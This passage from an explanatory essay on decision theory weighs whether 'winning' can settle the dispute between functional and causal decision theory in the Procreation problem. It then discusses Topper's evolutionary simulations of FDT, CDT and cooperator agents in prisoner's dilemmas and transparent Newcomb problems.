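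Caspar Oesterheld has argued that there is no agreed way to tell whether one theory does better than another, even in a single problem. Jesse Clifton and a co-author cite him in a broader argument that "winning" offers little help in choosing how to form beliefs and make decisions. They consider four things winning could mean: avoiding strategies that are certain to do worse than another, doing well in the long run, having done well in the past, and agreeing with intuitions about what to do.

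None of the four settles Procreation. Procreating is certain to do worse if the child's existence is already fixed, but neither act is certain to do worse if it is still in question. Judging by long-run success requires an agent that can try different strategies and learn from the results, but nobody can learn from never having existed. Past success is misleading because every childless person anyone has observed had a father who procreated. Many people feel strongly that the child should refrain, but Oesterheld denies that such intuitions are an objective measure of performance. Clifton and a co-author conclude that people must also rely on principles that they do not justify by success.

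Some critics think it is a mistake to compare FDT with CDT by their winnings, because the theories differ on what counts as an agent. CDT treats father and child as two agents, while FDT in effect treats them as one if they share a decision procedure. Defining an agent by her genes would also let identical twins do better than CDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma, so the critics recommend settling what counts as an agent before comparing the theories.

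A defender of FDT can reply that some definitions fit the evidence better than others. For example, if a father and child predictably made different choices, treating them as one agent would be a mistake. But even if we were certain that they shared a decision procedure, the evidence would not show whether the child should care about possibilities in which she was never born.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact about which theory is better until someone defines "better". Informal intuitions about choosing cannot supply that definition when a supposed choice, such as one between floating and falling, is very unlike an ordinary choice. A choice that helps determine whether the chooser was born is perhaps just as unlike an ordinary one.

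*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) takes success more seriously but requires it to generalize. EDT agents tend to get rich in Newcomb's problem, but Greene denies that this vindicates EDT, because they are less successful elsewhere. By this standard, neither Procreation nor Procreation* could settle much alone. We would need to know how each theory does across many problems between parents and children, which requires judging how common each kind of problem is.

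### Evolutionary simulations

An evolutionary simulation avoids some of these judgements by letting agents with higher payoffs reproduce more. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper has 10,000 agents play prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs, 100 times per generation. Each agent gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. At the end of each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied and less likely to be removed. The program also gives 0.1% of the agents a new type at random.

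The population begins with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors, who represent CDT. Before each game, each agent receives a signal of the other's type that is correct 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate only if the signal says that the other is an FDT agent. In the first generation they average 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they go on to dominate the population.

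The success of FDT agents depends on recognizing each other. When the signal of an agent's type was correct 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to take over at about 65%. They also need to be common enough. If only one agent in 100 follows FDT and the rest defect, a signal with 90% accuracy is right only about 15% of the time when it reads "FDT". Starting from a large CDT majority, FDT agents took over only because random changes of type added to their numbers.

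Topper also ran the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. With a predictor who was right 99% of the time and prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, FDT agents took over even when the population began with none. They quickly took over in three of six further runs with random prizes and accuracies.

These results show that FDT agents can spread when others can partly detect how they will choose, but not that natural selection would favour FDT's way of reasoning. A simple program that cooperated whenever it received the "FDT" signal would do just as well in the prisoner's dilemma. The simulation also does not include defectors that can imitate the signal. They would do better, averaging 9.4 against FDT agents, who average 6.7 against each other.

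The simulation also provides little evidence about parents and children. It includes inheritance, since a new agent almost always has the same type as the agent it was copied from. But the program pairs agents at random rather than with their relatives, and no agent chooses whether to reproduce. Agents with higher payoffs have more descendants, whereas in Procreation, having children makes the agent miserable.

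Suppose a simulation did include that choice. Each of 10,000 FDT agents has one child, and one child in 1,000 follows CDT instead. The 9,990 FDT children are 99.9% sure that they share their parent's theory, so they procreate and have lives worth 40. The ten CDT children don't procreate, so they have lives worth 100 but no descendants. The same happens in every generation. Which theory wins depends on whether we measure descendants or quality of life, since FDT followers have more descendants but worse lives.

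Even judged by number of descendants, FDT agents would not do better than every kind of CDT agent. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have favoured CDT agents who care about others, and a parent's concern for her child would be enough here. Suppose a CDT agent values her child's good life at a fraction w of her own. Procreating is then worth 40 + 100w to her and refraining is worth 100, so she procreates if w is above 60%. She needs no belief about how her father reasoned, because her own choice causes her child to exist. She would leave as many descendants as an FDT agent, and so would someone who simply enjoyed having children.
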